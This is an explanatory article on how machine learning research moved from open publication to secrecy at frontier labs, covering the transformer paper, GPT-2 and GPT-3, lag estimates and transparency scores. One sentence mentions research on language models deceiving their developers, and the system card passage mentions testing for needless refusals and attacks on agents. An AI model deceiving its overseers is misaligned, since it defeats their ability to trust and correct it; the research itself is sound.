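# Open publication in machine learning, its retreat at frontier labs, and the size of leads

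## What a machine learning lab can publish or withhold

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by hand. For a long time, its researchers, including those at large companies, routinely published their methods soon after finding them, mostly as preprints, which are papers posted online, free to read, before or without peer review. Many also released their code, and some released the finished models. Since 2023, the frontier labs, which are the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, have told outsiders far less about how they build them. People disagree about whether this keeps competitors behind, partly because the word "open" covers several different things that a lab can give away. For example, a lab can release a finished model and explain almost nothing about how it was made,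 or explain the method in full and keep the model.

### From raw text to a finished model

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. Its builders first choose an architecture, the layout of its calculations. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed survey of the science, most leading models use the transformer, whose attention mechanism identifies which parts of the input matter most for its meaning. Such a design is an algorithmic insight, a technique or piece of design knowledge that improves a model or makes it cheaper to train. A lab can publish the insight alone, in a few pages. It can also publish only a result, such as a test score, and withhold the insight, though rivals still learn that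 the result is achievable.

Developers and contract workers prepare the training data by gathering text, removing duplicates and harmful material, and balancing subjects and languages. The lab could publish the dataset itself, the code that filtered it, a list of sources with the share of each, or only the total size. These options reveal very different amounts. Islam and Zaman (2026) point out in *What Carries Forward?* that if a lab names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source, readers still do not know which pages it kept or what it did to them.

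Pretraining then runs the model through billions or trillions of examples. When the model predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units. These strengths are called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the resources to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that money buys compute, the calculation used in training and experiments. A competitor would most like to have the training recipe, the full set of choices that produced the model: architecture, data mix, settings, order of stages and fixes for failures. The training code contains some of the recipe, but seldom the reasons for the choices or a list of what the team tried and dropped.

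A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers improve it through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalize the others, based on human judgments or, in mathematics and programming, on automatic checks of whether an answer is right. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, so a lab that documented only its pretraining would leave out a good deal. Developers can publish this stage too. With *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss project published the weights from each stage of post-training in a separate repository, along with its code and data.

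A lab also chooses who can use a model. It may limit access to its own staff, or extend it to users of a chat application, programmers who send requests from their own software, customers who may also fine-tune the model, or anyone who downloads the weights. It can also offer the same weights on two sets of terms. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, offered one new model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and to vetted defenders of critical software as Claude Mythos 5. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic said it had made the model less effective for people developing frontier language models. A lab can also keep a model's existence secret.

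Labs also have tacit knowledge, which their staff use but have never written down, so none of these forms of disclosure conveys it. An example is an engineer's sense of which instabilities in a long training run will pass and which are a reason to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may enjoy an effective monopoly for a while even after sharing it. He also noted that firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill they need to keep up with the state of the art. If he is right, full publication would shorten a lead but not eliminate it. Secrecy can't fully protect a lead either, because employees know how the work is done and may take that knowledge to another lab.

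### Norms, laws, company policies and patents

A publication norm is a shared expectation in a field about what researchers disclose, when, and to whom. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, similarly divide the options for release into content, timing and distribution. Colleagues enforce such norms informally, by criticizing those who depart from them. When OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would hold back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, many prominent researchers publicly objected, and one suggested that the company was after publicity. Bostrom argued that companies competing for the best researchers also have a selfish reason to allow publication, because researchers prefer employers who let them publish and so build a reputation with peers and future employers.

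Machine learning's norm of openness was strong but never absolute. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed researchers in the field on how openly others should share various parts of their work, using a scale whose top value was "it must be shared every time". Respondents thought the field should encourage sharing but not require it. In practice, Whittlestone and Ovadya observed that few labs always published systems that were ready to run, and that many left out the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication.

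Developers must follow the law regardless of what their peers expect, and the state can punish violations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) cites the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act as recent examples. A company policy applies only to that company, which can change it. Google's stated policy in 2019 was that it would "generally seek to share" its research after reviewing each piece for the risk of abuse. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that OpenAI kept its weights closed and its training procedures secret from GPT-3 onward.

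Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to describe the invention publicly, in exchange for the right to stop others from using it for a limited time. A firm can therefore publish a method and still own it. In Bostrom's account, the openness that attracts researchers means refraining from trade secrecy, which leaves the firm free to patent.

### Open weights, open source and open research

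An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer discloses the data and the training method. Many people call such models "open source", but Björkegren considers "open weight" more accurate because labs typically release neither the training code nor a clear description of the training data.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, also defines the stricter term, open source AI. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. According to the Initiative's *Answers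 to Frequently Asked Questions*, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit groups, passed, while Llama 2 from Meta, Mixtral from Mistral and Grok from Elon Musk's companies did not.

Critics object that a developer can meet the definition without releasing all the training data. The Open Source Initiative allowed this so that open source AI would be possible in fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing the records. The security specialist Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that the training data are a neural network's source code, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its training data, and that requiring all of it would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Which side is right depends on the use, because the original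 data are usually unnecessary for adapting a model but are a large part of what someone would need to learn how to build its successor.

Open research means publishing ideas, methods and results in enough detail for others to build on them, with or without a model to download. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts model releases into three classes according to what they include. The lowest class, "Open Model", calls for the architecture, the final weights and a technical report, among other documents. The middle class also calls for training code, and the top class, "Open Science", adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and weights from partway through training.

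Whether a company releases its models' weights is a poor guide to how much else it discloses. Wan and colleagues gave thirteen companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. Those three fell in the same middle group as Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, whose flagship models are closed. The scores also cover topics such as usage policies and economic impact, so they measure open research only roughly.

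A released model can also be built on models that are less open. The makers of DR Tulu, a web search agent, released its weights, data and code, but they started from an open-weight model whose pretraining data and recipe are not fully available. DR Tulu therefore does not count as fully open by the standard of *Project Greenhouse* (2026). *Model Maps* (2026), which traces the models and datasets that go into other models, reports direct dependence on closed models even in the ancestry of OLMo 3, a leading fully open model.

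### Four cases

In a long 2022 paper, DeepMind, Google's AI lab, described the architecture and training of Flamingo, a model that takes in both images and text, but it withheld the weights. Bengio and colleagues use Flamingo as their example of a "fully closed" model because outsiders cannot interact with it at all. The research was still open, since a competitor who read the paper had the algorithmic insights and much of the recipe. That competitor would still have had to collect the data, pay for the compute and work out any details the paper omitted.

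Developers now commonly release model weights without properly describing the training data, so anyone can run, inspect and alter the models without learning how to make the next one. Islam and Zaman checked the official documents of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Of the 27 releases that were open-weight only, 23 gave the size of the dataset and five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it. None met the criteria for the mix of subjects, for data that others could reproduce, or for access to the training code. The criteria are strict, and some reports contained partial information that earned no credit. Still, disclosure declined within some model families. DeepSeek's releases scored 6 out of 24 three times, then 5, 4 and 3. Meta named its sources and their proportions for the first Llama but gave only broader descriptions for later ones.

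A long safety report can teach a rival lab little about how to build the model. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports its tests of the model, runs to 319 pages by Willison's count. It includes results on needless refusals, child safety and resistance to attack when the model works as an agent. It describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 is a clearer example, because the company discussed safety at length but explicitly declined to describe the architecture. Such reports are still useful to regulators and customers.

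The last case is a strong model that a company keeps internal. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed that the models exist and one thing they can do, but did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. Outsiders could not have seen this capability by comparing only publicly available models, and they know of it now because the two companies, in consultation with the US government, chose to disclose it.

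### Leads and lags

A developer's lead is the time between when it reaches a capability and when a rival does, and the rival's lag is the same interval. Unreleased models make this interval hard to measure. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a rival finishes and releases an equal one in October. The lag between the releases is three months, but the lag between the developers is nine. Bengio and colleagues found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Like other published estimates, theirs compares released models, so it measures the shorter interval, the one between releases.

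The size of leads matters because some arguments about catastrophic risk depend on whether one developer could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Bostrom gave arguments for and against long leads. If making a very advanced system safe took six months of extra work after the system was otherwise complete, or made it run a hundred times slower, a developer with a long lead could accept the delay or the slower system, while one with close competitors might lose its place to somebody less careful. But a long lead would also make it easier for a small group to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI and decide the future for everyone else. Publication affects both dangers because it makes access to methods more equal. If every developer had the same algorithms, Bostrom reasoned, they would differ mainly in compute and data, which can also put one developer far ahead.

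## How open publication worked and how it spread the transformer

Machine learning researchers won free access to papers first, and to code and trained models later and less completely. When the journal *Machine Learning* started in the mid-1980s, researchers had few ways to circulate a paper other than a printed journal. By 2001 they could put papers on the web, but the journal's publisher, Kluwer, still restricted access and charged universities and research centers $1,050 a year, according to LISNews, a library news site.

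Leslie Pack Kaelbling of MIT had already founded a free alternative, the web-based *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, in spring 2000 (Gavaghan, *The future's bright, the future's online*, 2001). On October 8, 2001, forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board announced that they had resigned. Michael Jordan of Berkeley circulated their letter, *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001), in which they objected that restricted access cut the field off from a much larger potential community and that authors received none of the revenue. Kluwer Academic Publishers replied in *Kluwer on Machine Learning* (2001) that its journal had unequaled prestige and rejected over 55% of submissions. But that prestige came from the authors and editors, who could take it elsewhere. By October 20, Kluwer was apparently letting authors post their own papers online,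 according to a moderators' note in Anderson's *Author/Inst. Self-Archiving* (2001), a message to a library mailing list.

Physicists have posted preprints on the server arXiv since 1991, and machine learning researchers adopted it widely in the 2010s. A preprint usually appears within days and carries a public date, while peer review takes months. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) collected 16,979 arXiv papers from 2018 to 2023 related to large language models. Some conferences also made peer review public. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which began in 2013, posts submissions, reviews and authors' replies on a public website, so anyone can read a new method and the reviewers' doubts about it even if the conference rejects the paper.

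Readers still had to get a published method working, and free software made this easier. Google released its framework TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch soon afterwards. Both automatically calculate how to adjust a network's weights, and both run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training. Someone who uses the same framework as a paper can often run its code with few changes. They can then check whether their copy scores as well as the original on public benchmarks, such as the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs and the WMT translation tests.

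### How much authors shared

Most papers in the early years of this period came without code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine all 56,800 papers that five leading AI conferences published from 2014 to 2024. Among the papers that reported experiments, the share that pointed readers to code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, the share that used openly available data rose from 68% to 91%, and the share that did both rose from 11% to 64%.

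In 2024, another 27% of the papers used open data but shared no code. Code often contains details that the paper omits. An earlier replication study had reproduced six of seven papers that came with both code and data, but only five of fifteen that came with data alone. Coakley and colleagues applied those two rates to the whole field and estimated that the reproducible share of papers rose from 28% to 64%. If the 27% had also shared code, the same calculation would have put the share at about 78%. These figures are rough because the rates come from 22 papers. The study also counted any link to code as sharing, without checking whether the code ran. In an older test that Coakley and colleagues cite, researchers managed to run the code for only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that supplied it.

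Conferences tried to encourage sharing with formal rules. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR only invited an optional statement. Coakley and colleagues found that documentation was already improving before the checklists, and no evidence that the checklists sped up the improvement overall. The main exception was that authors described their hardware more often, especially at NeurIPS. Researchers' expectations of one another seem to have mattered more than the rules.

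From 2018 onward, papers with at least one industry author tended to document their work more fully than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that this may be a selection effect. The industry share of conference papers has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, and companies may now mostly publish work that no longer gives them an edge. If so, published papers could become more open while companies withheld more of their most valuable research.

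### Why companies let their researchers publish

Academic careers depend heavily on credit for being first, and a dated preprint establishes priority quickly. Companies had to accommodate this when they began hiring many academics. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, reports that for about a decade companies attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs. Universities then built on the published results.

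Competition to publish first also made waiting uncomfortable. OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by several months in 2020, and a senior member of the company later told an interviewer that the delay was tense because another group could have published before them.

Some companies profited more directly. In September 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia published the code for Megatron, a large language model, but kept the trained weights. The code helped others train language models on Nvidia's chips. Releasing the weights might have hurt chip sales, because some customers would no longer have needed to train their own model.

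### The transformer paper and its code

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, on June 12, 2017. At the time, most of the best translation systems were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. They cannot process a word until they have finished the one before it, so they make poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. The transformer replaced this sequential reading with attention, which processes all the words of a training example together.

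For each word, the transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the key of every word by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A high total means that the other word is relevant. The transformer converts the totals into weights that add up to one (these are temporary weights, separate from the learned ones), and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. For a whole text at once, the calculation is

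Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values for all the words, dₖ is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that the model stops learning well.

The method was easy to copy because it consists mainly of multiplying tables of numbers, which GPUs and the free frameworks already did efficiently. A competent programmer could write the attention formula in a few lines, and the rest of the design used familiar parts.

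The transformer was worth copying because it gave better results with less training compute. On the standard English-to-German test, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, scored 26.36 and used more than three times as much compute. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a twenty-third of the earlier system's compute.

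The paper also disclosed most of the training recipe. Vaswani and colleagues gave the number of layers, the size of each component, the formula for changing the learning rate during training, and the settings that keep the model from memorizing its data. They trained on public datasets, including about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. Training on one machine with eight GPUs took 12 hours for the small model and three and a half days for the large one. They also reported the effects of changing the design, so other researchers could skip those experiments. For example, replacing the eight parallel attention calculations with a single one lowered the translation score by 0.9 points, while another way of representing word order made almost no difference. But the paper credits one author with testing "countless model variants" and lists only about twenty in its table of results, so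 knowledge of the other attempts stayed with the team.

A week later Google released the team's software. *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library* (Kaiser, 2017), written by one of the eight authors, describes what the software added to the paper: a working implementation, tested settings, scripts for preparing datasets, and small practical techniques that are hard to list in full. With it, a small transformer trained for one day on a single GPU scored 24.9, compared with the 24.6 that Google's previous translation system had reached after a day on 96 GPUs. A graduate student could therefore work with a nearly state-of-the-art system. The code also made it easier to apply the transformer to other tasks. Kaiser reports that the team set it up to analyze the grammar of English sentences in only a few days, and had very good results within a week.

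Google also patented the architecture. It filed its first application in May 2017, shortly before the preprint appeared, and received the patent in October 2019. OpenAI, Meta and many others still built their leading models on the transformer. Google had also released its code under the Apache 2.0 license, which gives users a license to the patents the code would otherwise infringe. Users lose that license if they sue someone for patent infringement over the code. The patent may therefore have helped Google defend itself against lawsuits, but it did little to preserve a technical lead.

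### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

By 2018, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), most state-of-the-art language systems used the transformer. Its advantage over older designs was especially large when developers pretrained a model before fine-tuning it for a particular task, as they were then starting to do.

The original transformer has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT-1, which used only the decoder. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in thousands of books before fine-tuning it. That October Google introduced BERT, which used only the encoder and learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Each company benefited from a spillover, research that a competitor had paid for. OpenAI used Google's architecture, and Google made one version of BERT the same size as GPT-1 so that it could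 compare its results with OpenAI's. Both companies released the weights of these models.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-2, was more than ten times larger than GPT-1 but had nearly the same design. It had 1.5 billion weights and learned from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. OpenAI worried that people would use its fluent text for spam, impersonation and false news. In February 2019 it published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the full model, the training code and the dataset. In what it called a staged release, OpenAI then published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

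Others were still able to build the model during the delay because the paper explained the method. In August 2019 two researchers at Brown University released a full-size version, about three months before OpenAI released the original. One of them later said that once Nvidia had published the Megatron code, a high school student with enough money could have done it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, also trained a similar model. It did not think the risks justified the delay, but it followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for the people who had thought hard about those risks. The staged release therefore depended partly on other developers choosing to cooperate.

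GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion weights and again used almost the same architecture. The paper's main result was that a model of this size could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. OpenAI published the main settings, the total compute and an account of how it had filtered Common Crawl, but did not release the weights, training code or finished dataset. It offered access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. A competitor now had most of the method and good evidence that it worked, but needed far more money to reproduce it than the transformer's eight GPUs had cost.

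### How long others took to match GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by the think tank Rethink Priorities in 2022, covers what happened next. Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. Seven of the nine were "GPT-3-like", meaning roughly that they were similar to GPT-3 in design and purpose and performed at least about as well. The other two were clearly weaker.

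DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Google took about 18 months to produce one, called PaLM. Meta, which was trying to replicate GPT-3, published its version, OPT-175B, after 23 months by Cottier's count, and let approved researchers download the weights. Companies announced these models well after finishing them. DeepMind did not publish its Gopher paper until December 2021, so publication dates alone would suggest a lag of 19 months instead of seven. The 23-month figure for Meta may be too low, because OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Cottier later wrote that it probably should not have counted as a successful replication.

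Cottier also estimated how much each kind of information helped, or would have helped, the developers who followed. The ranges in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

| Information | Did OpenAI publish it? | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's existence and results | Yes | Sped up language model scaling at DeepMind and Google by six months (1 to 18 months) |
| Training settings | Yes | Saved 8% of the compute needed for a replication (1% to 20%) |
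| Training code | No | Would have saved the volunteer group EleutherAI two months (1 to 6 months) and Meta two weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| A large enough dataset, or code to prepare one | No | Would have saved EleutherAI four weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |

The most useful disclosure for the strongest competitors was that scaling up worked so well. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but in Cottier's judgment they had lacked a clear sense of how useful a model like GPT-3 would be and how predictably it would improve with size. OpenAI could not have kept this from them for long while selling access to GPT-3. Public excitement grew most after people began posting examples of what they had done with the API.

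Code and settings mattered more to smaller groups. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's published settings because it could not afford to search for its own, which saved it an estimated two weeks in one part of the study and a month in another. Smaller releases also added up, which Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade". OpenAI never published its training software, but Nvidia filled much of that gap with later versions of its Megatron code, which Meta, AI21 Labs and EleutherAI all used. Meta also trained OPT-175B partly on a dataset that EleutherAI had assembled and released for free.

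Labs that read the published methods still needed compute, which Cottier considers the main obstacle, followed by engineering expertise. OpenAI spent an estimated $49 million on compute for GPT-3, counting experiments and failed runs. Two years later, Meta needed about $6 million for a similar model, largely because chips had improved. Gathering the raw data for GPT-3 would have cost only about $660,000. EleutherAI trained its largest model on donated compute and still fell short of GPT-3. Cottier was 85% confident that no academic group, very small company or government lab had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model on its own in those two years. Universities lacked the compute to use much of what the leading companies published about their methods. Albergotti reports that even at Stanford, researchers often said they didn't have enough for their doctoral theses.

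These estimates are uncertain because, as Cottier warns, many rest on intuition as well as evidence, some of the ranges span a factor of ten, and all the cases come from one narrow area of AI. The dates when models appeared are much more certain than how many months any one disclosure saved.

In all nine cases, the developers had published details of the architecture, settings and training process. Cottier thought they did so partly to make their results credible and partly to attract researchers. But Cottier expected that as models became more valuable, the desire to protect a lead would probably outweigh these reasons. Cottier therefore gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed, and a 65% chance that Google would openly release fewer of its best language models. These predictions can now be checked.

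The first prediction soon came true. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture in March 2023. Albergotti reported that by February 2024 leading companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Google had disclosed little about how Gemini, its most advanced family of models, worked, and it later tightened its internal rules on publication. It also did not release Gemini's weights, as the second prediction implied. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons.

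Cottier expected some developers to react against this secrecy, and gave a 70% chance that, over the next five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately spread what it had. That period runs until late 2027, but the prediction has held up so far. Meta, which Cottier had named as a candidate, released its Llama models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba followed with strong open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, which also fits the forecast.

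## What frontier labs stopped disclosing after GPT-4

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave other developers most of what they needed to copy the design of GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presented a much stronger model but left out nearly all of the same kinds of information.

### The GPT-3 paper and the GPT-4 report

The table compares the two documents. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model processes.

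| Item | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer with 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide, and 96 attention heads per layer | "Transformer-style" |
| Size | 175 billion weights | Withheld |
| Data sources | Filtered Common Crawl (60%), web pages linked from Reddit (22%), two collections of books (8% each), Wikipedia (3%) | Public data, such as internet data, and licensed data |
| Data preparation | 45 terabytes of Common Crawl filtered to 570 gigabytes, with the method in an appendix | Withheld |
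| Length of training | 300 billion tokens | Withheld |
| Main settings | 3.2 million tokens per step, learning rate of 0.00006 | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training compute | About 3.1 × 10²³ operations | Withheld |
| Post-training | None | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, without details |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

The GPT-3 paper had gaps too. For example, Brown and colleagues called the two book collections only "Books1" and "Books2" and did not say where they came from.

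In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI briefly explained why it withheld details, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge the day after the release that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to matter more as models became more capable. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI objected that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where they should not use it.

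OpenAI did publish one substantial finding about training. A run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to tune by trial and error, so the team trained small models in the same way and extrapolated from them with the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the training compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The constant c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute was used. The team fitted a, b and c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training run began. The team also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But OpenAI did not state the constants, and its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Rivals could learn that such forecasts work at this scale, but not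 how much compute GPT-4 had needed.

OpenAI was also fairly frank about its tests. It disclosed that it had included in GPT-4's training data part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. It had also accidentally mixed in parts of another test, BIG-bench, so it left that test out of its results. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent by presenting test scores, safety findings and limitations together.

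### Google, Anthropic and Meta

The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products. In 2022 Google had published the size, number of layers, data mix and training hardware of its PaLM model. In its May 2023 report on the successor, PaLM 2, Google withheld the model's size and the details of its architecture.

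DeepMind, which absorbed Google's other main AI research group in 2023, later tightened its rules on publishing research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts an April 2025 Financial Times article, which reports that DeepMind now holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often have to persuade several staff members before they can publish. One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

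The Financial Times interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists for its article, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that the new rules would stifle innovation. Former researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the lab told the newspaper that DeepMind does not block papers on security flaws, but gives the affected company time to fix them first.

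The embargo may matter less than the approval process. DeepMind published the Gopher paper about a year after finishing the model, so long delays predate the embargo. A delayed paper also eventually comes out, whereas a lab that rejects unflattering papers can keep those results secret indefinitely. Outsiders then see a selection of research that makes the lab's products look better than they are.

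Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research, including work on how models can deceive their developers and on what happens inside them. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement from March 2023, it said that it generally does not publish work on making AI more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. Albergotti reported the competitive reason a year later, though a company can have both. Anthropic has never published the size of a Claude model.

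It isn't always clear which category research belongs to. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, then learns from its own judgments of which answers are better. Anthropic presented it as a way to make models harmless, but it also reduces the need for human labelers, which is useful to any developer doing post-training.

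Meta kept publishing for longer than the other labs. Its Llama 3 paper of July 2024 gave the largest model's size, 405 billion weights, and the amount of training data, about 15.6 trillion tokens. It also reported 419 unexpected interruptions during one 54-day period of training, most of them due to hardware. Labs rarely publish this kind of practical experience. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued at the time that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not make its money by selling access to models.

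Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card, a short document about the model, but no comparable paper. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta's flagship models of 2026, the Muse series, are closed. By then Meta had committed enormous sums to AI, so it also had stronger commercial reasons to keep its methods secret.

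### How much disclosure has declined

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 of these concern how the company built its model, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it. One indicator, for example, is whether the company discloses the compute used in the final training run. Two members of the Index team score each indicator separately, and they agreed on 89% of them in 2025. Companies can then contest their scores or disclose more, and this raised the average score by almost ten points.

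Wan and colleagues report that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. These averages cover different groups of companies, however. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
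| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

The average for these nine fell only from 55 to 49. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged 63, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, averaged about 22. Most of the 18-point fall therefore came from changes in which companies the Index covered. Still, every company in the table that competes at or near the frontier lost points, and Meta and Mistral lost many.

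The criteria also changed. Of the 100 indicators for 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised versions of old ones, and only nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. Previously a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list those it specifically optimized during post-training. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports that revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 only seven submitted reports, and the Index team searched public documents for the other six, including Mistral and Anthropic. Part of Mistral's fall may therefore reflect its decision not to take part.

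Some comparisons do not depend on the changed criteria. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. About half of the companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions.

In the 2025 results, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three of the 34 points for disclosing how they built their models. OpenAI and Anthropic got no points on compute or the properties of their data, but full marks on the protections they offer to businesses and others who use their models. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

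A broader study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues examined the scientific papers of all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that had existed between 1998 and 2025. 许 (2026) describes the study in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a report for the newspaper *China Science Daily*. The researchers found 2,077 papers and preprints with a company employee as first or corresponding author, positions that usually mean the person led or directed the work. More than half of the companies had none, and all the unicorns together produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.

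The top 5% of companies accounted for more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone for nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had five or more qualifying papers. Ioannidis asked how anyone could know whether the companies' claims were true and reproducible without published research.

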